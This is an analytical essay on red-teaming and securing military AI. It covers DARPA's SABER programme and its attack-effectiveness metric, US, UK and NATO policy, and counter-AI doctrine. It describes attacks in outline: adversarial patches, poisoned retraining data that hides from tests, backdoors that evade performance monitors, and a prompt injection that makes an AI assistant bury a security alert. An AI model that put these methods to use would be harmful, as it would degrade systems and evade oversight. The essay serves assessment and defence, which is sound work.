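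The reply is convincing only if the people who receive the score can see the answers used to produce it. Shapira and colleagues withheld the owners' answers to protect confidentiality, so outside readers cannot challenge them, and a ministry's answers would probably be classified. A briefing could still give a range of scores and identify the answer that affects it most. For the patch in the example, that is the height from which the enemy's drones search for trucks, which soldiers at the front may already know. The success rate has to come from tests on the right kind of system, such as the tests used for the effectiveness metric in DARPA's SABER programme.

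## Testing attacks in field exercises

In March 2025 DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to attack military robots in realistic conditions and measure the effects.

### Why the risk was still unknown

Researchers had been fooling AI models for more than a decade, but nobody had demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and the Pentagon had little ability to assess the systems it had already deployed. DARPA's web page for its SABER programme therefore described the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

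DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, notes that most laboratory tests rely on easy access and controlled conditions. DARPA therefore treated published results as an upper bound on what an attack could achieve, and left open how close a real attack would come to it.

That is sensible for a single attack, such as a patch, but less safe for combined attacks. An intruder who steals a detector's weights can compute a better patch than someone who has to guess, and jamming one sensor may leave a vehicle dependent on the sensor the patch fools. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, made a similar point in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025): "what we haven't fully explored is how an adversary can combine these things".

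Pentagon testers already have an established six-phase procedure for testing systems against hacking, which starts with a system's security requirements and ends with an assessment in which a red team attacks it. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to potential bidders, Bastian (2025) argued that AI security had nothing comparable. He said the Pentagon lacked adequate tools, tested procedures, a range for combining physical and digital attacks, and guidelines for certifying an AI red team. He was making the case for a new programme, so he had reason to stress the gaps.

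### Three teams and two exercises

SABER lasts 24 months and involves three groups:

- Contractors find or develop ways to attack AI, and one of them combines the results into a single toolkit.
- The "blue" team, made up of developers with existing government research contracts, supplies the vehicles and drones.
- A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects.

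The contractors and the government team form the AI red team. They use adversarial machine learning, hacking, electronic warfare and physical methods such as printed patches. DARPA wants them to link these methods into a sequence that ends with an AI component failing. Bastian's slides mark eight places to interfere, including the scene, the sensors, the training database, the model and the feed that carries its results. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

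| | Ground exercise | Air exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical camera, perhaps a thermal one |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In any direction |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed towards a goal | Lower the success rate of reconnaissance or strike missions |
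| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |

Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first, the red team uses only existing methods, which gives a baseline. Later experiments add the contractors' new tools. Between experiments, the team can learn from a failed patch and print another, which a single day of filming does not allow.

In SABER, an attack counts only if it works through the system's AI. The red team may hack into a vehicle to copy its model's weights or alter them to make the vehicle steer badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule focuses the exercise on the weaknesses that AI adds, but SABER will not establish whether ordinary jamming or a physical obstacle, such as a felled tree, would stop the same vehicle for less money.

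One of DARPA's examples shows how testing could miss an attack. An intruder poisons the data used to retrain a vehicle's perception model so that the model performs badly in one kind of environment but still does well on test ranges.

### How much the attackers know

Under the call for proposals, the red team gets no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights in advance. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the team will receive general information about each system, and that the exercises will try white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. "Hidden-box" presumably means that the attacker can't even query the model. The two documents are consistent if the team normally has to earn its access and DARPA reveals more in some runs to see how much difference it makes.

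Field runs that vary the attacker's knowledge of the model could be among the most useful in the programme. In RAND's laboratory test, extra knowledge of the model added little to the damage, but even the least informed attacker could edit every pixel. Knowledge may matter much more in the field, where a patch has to work despite glare, distance and a poor guess about the model. DARPA would have to report the results for each of the four levels of access separately, because an average would not represent any real attacker.

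Some of DARPA's other answers to bidders set more demanding conditions than most academic tests do. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors at once. It has no guarantee that the blue team will train on its poisoned data, though DARPA plans to test poisoned data pipelines. The exercises will also assess how easily a defender could notice an attack, taking into account decisions made by a person supervising the machine.

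### Contracts, but no public results

In February 2026, DARPA awarded SABER contracts of $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million to BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. The announced awards total about $12.6 million. None of the announcements identifies the contractor responsible for the toolkit.

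HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), an entry in a database of government contracts, records 51 bids and dates BAE's contract from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If SABER's schedule started on the same day, the ground exercise began in June 2026, three of its four experiments were due by the end of November, and the drone exercise will run from March to November 2027. The actual dates may be later, since Kitware announced its contract three months after the others.

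No results from any experiment were public by early December 2026. Full results may never be made public, because participants in the exercises need secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. The operational risk therefore remains about as uncertain to people outside the programme as it was in March 2025. The lack of public results is not evidence of whether the attacks worked.

### How SABER scores an attack

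DARPA's measure of success is the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the share of the system's performance that remains after the attack. If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and manages 10 under attack, P is 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The three θs are the weights given to these quantities, and they add up to one. A higher score means a better attack.

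The table scores two invented attacks, along with the option of doing nothing, which costs nothing and leaves performance intact.

| Option | P | T | C | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick, cheap, moderate damage | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| B: slow, expensive, severe damage | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.875 | 3.33 |
| Doing nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.25 |

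Attack A scores twice as high as attack B when the criteria have equal weights, but B scores higher when performance gets a weight of 0.8. The ranking therefore depends on how someone chooses to prioritise the criteria.

The bottom row is more troubling. With equal weights, doing nothing beats an attack that destroys 80% of the system's performance. In general, an attack scores higher than doing nothing only if:

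θP × (1 − P) > θT·T + θC·C

An attack passes this test if its weighted damage exceeds its weighted time and cost. If time and cost share the remaining weight equally, B passes once the weight on performance rises above about 0.47, and it overtakes A at about 0.65. Evaluators should check proposed weights this way before using them, and settle on them before seeing the results, because it is easy to find weights afterwards that favour a preferred attack.

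The right weights also depend on who is using the score. A patrol with one night to prepare has good reason to weight time heavily. A defender should be wary of weighting cost heavily, because a hostile state may be willing to pay for B, and a low score would make a severe threat look minor. A defender could instead discard the attacks that no plausible enemy could afford or deliver in time, then rank the rest by the damage they do. DARPA intended ARTE to identify a range of workable trade-offs rather than one winner, which is a good reason to publish P, T and C next to every score.

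DARPA expects the score to rise 10% above the baseline by the third month of each exercise, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth. The red team could reach these targets without doing any more damage. With equal weights, attack A's score would rise 40% if its time and cost together fell from 0.3 to about 0.07, even with no change in the vehicle's speed. That reduction would help the attacker, but it would not show that the vehicle was more vulnerable.

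SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest methods assesses a system better than a team without them. A rising score would not prove that the new tools work, because by the ninth month the red team will also have spent eight months getting to know one vehicle. A second team with the same experience but only the old tools would help to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of experience, but the public plan does not include one.

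Scores from the two exercises will not be directly comparable either, because DARPA may change the weights and will decide how to rescale time and cost after each baseline experiment. In the slides, Bastian calls the inverse of the score a proxy for operational security risk, but the inverse falls as attacks improve, so a low value must mean high risk. He also lists the drones' mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Dividing failures by successes would make a highly effective attack look harmless, so it is safer to use the definition in the call for proposals, which is performance with the attack divided by performance without it.

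### Whether the model failed or the mission did

SABER measures speed and completed missions rather than the accuracy of a detector. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026), a paper on civilian security testing, makes the general case for this choice. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a computer system, and they traditionally succeed when they gain access or control. The paper argues that an attack on AI should count as successful when it makes the system violate an operational objective, even without a break-in.

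The main example is an indirect prompt injection that makes an AI assistant mark a serious security alert as minor, so no analyst sees it. The attack succeeds without compromising any passwords or servers.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the attacker has a feasible route, the assumptions about what the attacker can do are stated, the system's behaviour observably changes, and the objective is harmed. A wrong label alone is therefore not enough. Most of the patch experiments described earlier would show a change in behaviour but not harm to the objective. RAND's printed patches, for instance, disturbed the detections of a Jeep but did not hide it.

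Red teams may need to change how they design attacks. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE* (2026), a slide presentation by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposes that red teams design attacks to cause the most harmful behaviour in the whole system, instead of their traditional task of getting past security controls. The institute tried the idea in a wargame in which the defenders used a structured analysis of the system to anticipate attacks.

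By this standard, average speed is an imperfect measure for SABER's ground vehicle. Suppose the vehicle has to deliver supplies 30 kilometres away within three hours and normally averages 20 kilometres an hour. An attack that leaves it with 60% of its speed delays it by an hour, but it arrives with half an hour to spare. An attack that leaves it with 40% makes it 45 minutes late. ARTE would record a moderate difference between the two attacks, even though only the first mission would succeed. Average speed could also miss an attack that sends the vehicle to the wrong place without slowing it.

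Measuring an attack by mission success takes many runs, because each run gives only one yes-or-no result. If drones normally complete 80% of their missions and an attack cuts this to 50%, a standard calculation gives about 39 missions with the attack and 39 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is 78 flights for a single attack, and an experiment lasts only about a week. Mission success also hides near misses. A detector may fail badly in a run that still succeeds because the drone approached from a lucky angle, and the same failure could ruin a later mission. Testers therefore have good reason to record the model's errors too, and to use mission results to decide which errors matter.

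### Two platforms and an imitated enemy

SABER will examine one kind of ground vehicle and one kind of drone. Bastian argues that the two differ enough in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement for the lessons to carry over to new systems. Procedures, such as how to plan a combined attack, may carry over, but success rates are less likely to, since even the Australian patches described earlier worked much better on some cars than on others.

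The programme also excludes generative AI, so it will provide no evidence about prompt injection or about the agents that Army Cyber Command is building. DARPA chose models that classify and detect because it expected armed forces to use them widely in the near term. It told bidders to assume that the machines operate independently rather than in swarms, though it might experiment with groups.

The red team imitating the enemy consists of cleared American specialists who attack the same system four times in nine months and receive some information about it. A foreign intelligence service might have studied a stolen copy for years, or might have only a blurred photograph, and its engineers could think of something that the red team has not. Success in an exercise therefore proves that an attack is possible with that team's knowledge and resources, while failure gives limited reassurance. Because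 the systems under attack are also American, the results are more directly relevant to defending them than to judging the chances of fooling another country's drone.

SABER looks for weaknesses and leaves others to fix them. The red team will share its findings with the developers, which is useful but makes the scores harder to interpret. If the developers fix a weakness between experiments, the red team's score may fall even though the team has improved.

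### What routine testing can find

A research programme can test two systems, but everything else the Pentagon buys depends on its ordinary testers. In 2023, a National Academies committee examined how well the US Air Force's test procedures would cope with attacks on AI. It found that existing tests can detect an attack that pushes performance below the required level, even if testers don't know the cause. The committee's definition of "AI corruption" includes heavy rain on a sensor as well as deliberate sabotage.

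Backdoors are much harder to catch because nobody can test every possible trigger. The committee proposed making backdoors difficult to plant and adding a monitor to detect falling performance while the AI is in use. Testers would then simulate a backdoor attack and check that the monitor detects it. The committee recognised that this suits an attack that degrades performance generally. A backdoor that hides one launcher on one day might not lower average performance enough for any monitor to detect.

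The committee also concluded that testers can check only for detectable threats that a red team has already discovered. It therefore wanted red teams and testers to work closely together. It expected attacks on AI to develop the way attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s, with a rush of new methods followed by more comprehensive defences.

Pentagon policy already requires some of this testing. Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, makes the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, responsible for judging whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under its oversight have met testing standards "in realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". This duty does not extend to weapons the office doesn't oversee, or to AI systems that aren't weapons, such as self-driving supply trucks. It is also hard to carry out. Two years after the directive,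 Bastian was still telling bidders that no adequate tools existed for operational AI red-teaming.

In December 2025, *Weapon Systems Testing*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon update its general testing policies to support modernisation.

### The test office after the cuts

DOT&E is an obvious candidate to use SABER's methods, and Bastian named it among the programme's partners. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight,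 puts the loss at more than half the staff and reports that the office removed 99 programmes from its oversight list. CBS News had reported that the office was evaluating more than 230 systems at the time of the cuts. If the two counts are comparable, the office stopped overseeing about four in ten programmes, though GAO found that several factors contributed to the shorter list.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes, but also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. These findings concern weapons in general, but a shortage of expertise would also harm the testing of AI. An official who has never worked on machine learning may accept a test on clear-weather images without recognising its limits.

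DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route for buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). After the cuts, GAO asked whether explicit requirements were now needed to ensure that this oversight happens. It also raised DOT&E's need for more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes. AI developers have an interest in the fast route because their products go out of date quickly, so some of the systems that most need testing against an active opponent could be among the least supervised.

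DOT&E's own account was more positive. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, acting director Carroll Quade wrote that the office had continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing and providing independent evaluations. This is consistent with GAO's findings only if "adequate" allows for less depth.

Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported at the end of August that the Pentagon's weapons testing office had taken all its public reports off its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, had written to Hegseth that month to object, while the Pentagon defended the cuts to the office as a way to save money. The annual reports were one of the few places where a reader without a security clearance could learn whether a new weapon had been tested against a realistic opponent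 before it reached the troops.

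## How the findings enter defensive policy and doctrine

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had set up, warned that the United States was leaving its own AI open to attack. The commission wrote in *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* that, with rare exceptions, protection had been "an afterthought in engineering and fielding AI systems". It cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine learning.

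Its two main recommendations were that every agency use a threat framework to work out how an enemy could attack its key AI systems and how to defend them, and that the government create dedicated red teams. These teams could be shared between many projects because so few people had the skills.

*AI Security*, an excerpt from Siva Kumar and Anderson's 2023 book, reports that Congress put more than 19 of the commission's recommendations into a defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The commission also strengthened the position of Jane Pinelis, who ran AI testing at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and had been trying to persuade the Pentagon to take the problem seriously. Many agencies followed the advice to adopt AI, but very few invested in securing it.

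Zhang and colleagues at RAND rated the danger lower, but they also wanted the Pentagon to assess each system separately. They proposed asking whether the enemy wants to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do to the model's output, what the attack would cost, and what a remedy would cost the defender. They also advised protecting model weights and training data, combining sensors, and assigning people to watch for patterns of failure. Their questions let an assessor stop early if the enemy has nothing to gain or no way to attack the system. However, they studied only attacks that hide objects, so an agency that relied on their study alone could overlook poisoning.

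### Which texts bind

The commission and RAND could advise but not give orders. Their advice affects soldiers or suppliers only after someone with authority turns it into a rule.

| Kind of text | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | NATO's AI strategy | Sets aims, which members pursue through their own rules |
| Law | US defence authorisation act | Binds the Pentagon, often by ordering it to write a policy |
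| Presidential memorandum | NSPM-11, on AI in national security | Binds agencies |
| Departmental directive | Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | Binds the department's staff and programmes |
| Procurement requirement | A security clause in a contract | Binds the supplier that signs it |
| Security guidance | Advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) | Optional, unless a rule or contract makes it compulsory |
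| Doctrine | Air Force doctrine | Commanders should follow it but may use their judgement |
| Unit training | A drill for drone operators | Binds troops through their commander's orders |

Binding documents tend to be general, and the practical detail usually appears in guidance and training. A force can therefore be strictly required to protect its AI without having to pass any particular test.

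### The directive on autonomous weapons

The clearest U.S. rule on the subject is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires the armed services to design any AI in these weapons to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testing and training must also give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This resembles RAND's advice to consider what a real enemy could do, though that doesn't prove RAND influenced the wording.

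The first version of the directive dates from November 2012, about a year before researchers found a general way to compute evasion attacks. It already listed enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The 2023 version added the requirement about AI, but the timing had little to do with research. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, told reporters that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to Breaking Defense. On that schedule, a new finding could take most of a decade to affect the text.

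The directive also requires a fallback. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement in line with its commander's intentions, it must stop or request operator input. This helps only if the weapon detects the problem. A model that classifies a friendly truck as hostile with high confidence may give no warning. An enemy who only wants to stop the weapon can also try to trigger the fallback. Testers therefore need to find out whether the fallback works under attack and how easily an enemy could trigger it.

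The directive's approval rules also affect how quickly a force can respond to new attacks. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs fresh approval if its algorithms, or the countermeasures expected against it, differ substantially from those already approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether retraining a model to recognise striped trucks would require fresh approval. Requiring it could delay the fix until long after the enemy has switched to a different pattern, but without it a model that behaves differently could enter service with no senior review.

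The directive covers only weapons, so it seems to leave out software that only searches surveillance images, like the system in RAND's scenario, even when a missile later strikes what the software finds. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. That change would extend the resilience requirement to many more of the models that patches are meant to fool. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a more modest update of the definitions.

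### The American orders of 2025 and 2026

The 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. He did so in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

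Annual reviews would let research findings reach the directive much sooner. But the revised weapons directive was due a month before the test methods it would need to refer to. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI and a strategy setting baseline security practices. Reviewers must see the methods before publication, and some methods may remain classified.

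NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, the traditional aims of computer security. An adversarial patch on a truck fits this definition poorly, because the model stays secret, unaltered and running but gives the wrong answer. The memorandum's definition of incident response does cover loss of performance from "adversarial attacks". Unless an agency reads "integrity" broadly, it could therefore have to respond to a successful patch without having had a clear duty to prevent it.

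In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and supply-chain attacks, among other threats. The act also calls for a security framework that the Pentagon would build into its procurement rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has since approved further measures, but these are not binding unless they become law.

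Suppliers may first feel the effect through their contracts. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that neither a company nor an enemy can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which troops depend. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's general principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The government can enforce a clause more easily than a principle, by withholding payment or ending the contract, but only if the clause sets a standard that a supplier can fail.

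### Britain, NATO, doctrine and Australia

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its main rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. It published them as a directive, which staff must follow, rather than as guidance on how to comply. The rules put into practice ethical principles that require AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The word "demonstrably" means that the programme has to prove this, but it does not define how strong an attack the system must withstand.

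NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. The 2021 version called on members to protect their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage, and to test its security and robustness throughout its life. It also proposed security certification, with threat analysis and audits designed for AI. NATO leaves much of this to national procedures, so two allies could certify similar detectors after very different tests.

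The US Air Force published a doctrine note on AI in April 2025. The service describes its doctrine as authoritative but not directive, so commanders can use their judgement. Under Directive 3000.09, the services must periodically review doctrine and training so that operators and commanders understand how an enemy's actions could limit a weapon. A lesson can reach troops this way well before anyone rewrites a directive. For example, if crews report that their detector misses trucks with a certain pattern, their commander can tell them the same day to check the thermal camera.

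Australian thinking is available mainly as professional debate. In a December 2025 article on The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, Shaza Arif recommends including attacks on AI in war games and using independent types of sensor, so that one attack cannot disable the whole system. Her advice on sensors matches RAND's. She points out that software which explains a model's decisions can expose false patterns but doesn't make the model more robust. She also warns that manipulated data could lead a government to escalate a crisis by mistake, and suggests that rival states agree on ways to tell each other when their systems behave strangely. The article is her own view rather than official policy, and it reports no tests.

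### Threats without a pass mark

These policies mention deliberate attacks or require security against them, but none of the provisions above sets a minimum score for systems under attack. Directive 3000.09 leaves test standards to other Pentagon offices. It calls for concrete, testable requirements for the non-AI parts of a weapon. For AI, it calls on officials to write such requirements for the department's ethical principles, which include reliability.

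Other areas of computer security have much stricter standards. David Evans, a computer security professor, told Siva Kumar and Anderson that an attack on an operating system's protections should have less than a 1 in 400 million chance of success. The two writers estimated in 2023 that attackers could defeat even well-defended machine-learning models in about half of all attempts. Attackers outside experiments would often succeed less, but no model in the experiments described earlier comes close to the operating-system standard.

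Testing alone could not prove that a model met that standard either. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than once in 400 million attempts, testers would need about 1.2 billion independent trials without a success. Confidence in encryption comes largely from mathematics, and nothing comparable exists for most military models.

A lower pass mark is feasible if the rule also describes the attacker. For example, the rule could require that a red team with a month to prepare and no access to the model's weights succeed in hiding a truck from a drone at 50 metres in no more than 10% of attempts. Supporting that claim at the same level of confidence would take 29 independent trials without a successful attack. If the rule gave only the 10% limit, a developer could easily pass by choosing a weak attacker.

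There are good reasons to leave such a numerical limit out of a general directive. A suitable limit for a supply truck could be far too lenient for a missile, attacks change every year, and a published limit could help an enemy plan. But someone still has to set a limit for each system, and the operational test office that shares this responsibility has lost many of its staff.

### Keeping models secret

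Model secrecy is one example of how a finding becomes a rule. In RAND's experiment, even the least informed attacker did most of the damage that a fully informed one could. Zhang and colleagues still advised the Pentagon to protect weights and training data first, but added in a note that the Pentagon should weigh the benefit of secrecy against its drawbacks.

The figures suggest that training data may deserve more protection than it usually gets. If an enemy can guess the model's design, which the researchers think is often possible in broad terms, keeping only the weights secret would reduce the loss of accuracy from 65 percentage points to 63. Keeping the data secret as well would reduce it to 58. These differences are small and come from a single experiment, so they are a reason to repeat the test on a military model before drawing up a rule.

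Official guidance takes a similar approach. In April 2024, the NSA and allied agencies advised organisations to store model weights in isolated, tightly controlled systems. Directive 3000.09 already required appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms in autonomous weapons, and NSPM-11's baseline practices could extend similar duties across the national security agencies. The memorandum also orders partnerships with companies to counter malicious distillation, a form of model extraction. To apply the rule on the battlefield, a contract might require encryption on a drone's computer, and a crew might learn to wipe or destroy a drone that comes down in enemy territory.

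None of this shows that RAND's advice caused the rules. Governments also want to protect models because they are expensive, a thief could use them, and someone with access to the weights may be able to plant a backdoor. Secrecy may be much more useful for those purposes than it was in the experiment, where it saved a few points of accuracy.

Other parts of the same policy work against secrecy. The White House wants agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI and to exchange models across several secure networks. An enemy can download an open model and develop attacks on it, and each additional network gives the enemy another place to steal a private model.

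Secrecy hides a model's weaknesses from friendly experts. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this by requiring that weapons use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can examine and audit. If those personnel include an independent red team with full access to the model, outsiders can look for faults while the owner keeps it hidden from enemies, but if they include only the developer and the programme office, secrecy may mainly protect them from criticism.

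### Speed against security

Advocates of faster adoption argue that delay is a security risk. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that kept advanced tools from American forces while rivals continued to deploy theirs. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that the memorandum also aims to protect systems from foreign theft and manipulation.

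Critics fear that the security work will suffer when the two aims conflict. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Defense Secretary Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revised directive sped up fielding or compressed testing. A case in Siva Kumar and Anderson's excerpt supports this concern. The accuracy of an experimental Air Force system for detecting missiles fell from 90% to about 25% in field tests, without any attack, because it had learned to recognise missiles from one angle. The tests kept the system out of service, but it might have been fielded on a shorter schedule.

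The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* makes a similar argument about intelligence analysis, where manipulated AI might miss an important pattern without anyone noticing. The example is hypothetical, so it illustrates the possible harm but doesn't show how likely it is.

A defence official answered such concerns by saying that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive is less definite, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It allows some weapons, once activated, to select and attack targets without further human action. Arif points out that bringing people back into each decision reduces the speed that armed forces want from AI.

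A simple comparison shows what the two sides need to settle. Let p be the chance that a system has a serious weakness, r the chance that testing would find it in time to fix it, and L the harm if an enemy exploited it. Let d be the delay in months and B the system's benefit per month, in the same units as L. Testing first is worthwhile if:

p × r × L > d × B

Suppose p is 0.2, L is 100, the tests take three months and the system is worth 5 a month. The delay loses 15. A test that finds half of all serious weaknesses saves 10, so fielding the system immediately would be better. A test that finds 90% saves 18, which justifies the wait. The numbers are invented, and a real decision would also allow for a limited trial during testing. But the example shows why the missing standards matter to both sides, since a poor test can take as long as a good one and give much less protection.

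Speed and security can also support each other, since quick procurement and approval would help a force replace a model that an enemy has learned to defeat. Early fielding is easiest to justify for a tool whose mistakes are visible and reversible, such as one that drafts supply requests for a clerk to check. It is much harder to justify for a detector whose misses go unnoticed, or for a weapon whose first mistake could kill friendly troops.

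## Attacking an opponent's AI in doctrine and law

A force has reason to look for the same weaknesses in an opponent's AI that it tries to remove from its own. In 2019, Breaking Defense quoted Nick Wager of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency calling the weakness of autonomous systems "as much opportunity as that is vulnerability". Much of the public writing on how to exploit such weaknesses consists of essays by individual officers and analysts, so it is a poor guide to what any force can do.

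### Counter-AI and the methods it overlaps with

Counter-AI is any measure, technical or not, meant to make an opponent's AI-enabled system fail or mislead its users. It is defined by its purpose, whereas cyber attack, electronic warfare and military deception are defined by their methods. Cyber attack works through computer systems, electronic warfare through radio and other electromagnetic energy, and military deception through false beliefs. One operation can therefore be both counter-AI and one of these. A planner can check whether a measure exploits a weakness specific to the AI by imagining people doing the model's job. If the measure would work just as well on them, it doesn't depend on the AI.

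Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study funded by NATO's chief scientist, asks whether poisoning an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation, and leaves the allies to decide. Breaking into an enemy's training database to relabel images is a cyber attack with a counter-AI purpose, but painted decoys that enemy drones photograph could mislead a model trained on those photographs in the same way. The classification affects who can give the order, because NATO relies on member governments for certain cyber operations, whereas a local commander could presumably have a decoy painted.

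The borderline case with electronic warfare is a transmitter that floods the spectrum with false signals to make the enemy's software waste time sorting them. Human operators would struggle with the same flood, so this is ordinary electronic warfare even when the target is an AI system. The attack would exploit the AI specifically if engineers had computed signals that a particular classifier misidentifies but a trained operator identifies correctly.

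Counter-AI is hard to distinguish from military deception when a decoy, such as an inflatable launcher, fools both an analyst and a model. If the decoy's makers adjusted its heat and radar echo until a captured enemy model classified it as a real launcher, it would be both. Russia's striped trucks are a clearer case of counter-AI, because the paint could fool only machines, and retraining could therefore defeat it.

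### Chinese writing on data, algorithms and computing power

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has no public doctrine devoted to military AI. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, found that China had published no strategic document on it, although the country's 2015 and 2019 military strategies mention AI briefly. Those strategies describe an expected shift from "informatised" warfare, which depends on networks and precision weapons, to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is central. More detailed ideas appear in textbooks, journals and *PLA Daily*, the official military newspaper. An article in the newspaper shows what the PLA is willing to discuss in public, but it is not an order, and the writer may be arguing for something the PLA lacks.

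The idea of deceiving machines predates the current interest in language models. On 1 April 2021, PLA Daily (2021) predicted that military deception would spread from people to machines, because future weapons would learn from data, choose targets and strike by themselves. Its example was the deception before the Normandy landings, when the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and bombed two targets near Calais for every one in Normandy. Its advice to officers was mainly about how to avoid being fooled, by gathering data from several sources and checking it repeatedly.

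A *PLA Daily* article from May 2025 advocated attack more openly. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, it divided an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that attacking all three at once is the most reliable approach.

Attacks on data include feeding the enemy useless data, inserting corrupted examples into its training set, and using coatings and emitters to give one type of vehicle the radar echo, heat or engine vibration of another. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and logical tricks, or corrupt the reward signals used to measure a system's performance. Attacks on computing power include missile strikes and hacking against data centres, and electromagnetic noise that occupies processors.

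To craft an adversarial input, an attacker needs the model or a good substitute, while bombing a data centre requires only its location and a weapon that can reach it. *AI Warfare*, by Wang, Makanju and Shao, cites Iranian drone strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026. Bombing a data centre works against any model running there, but not against one running on board a drone.

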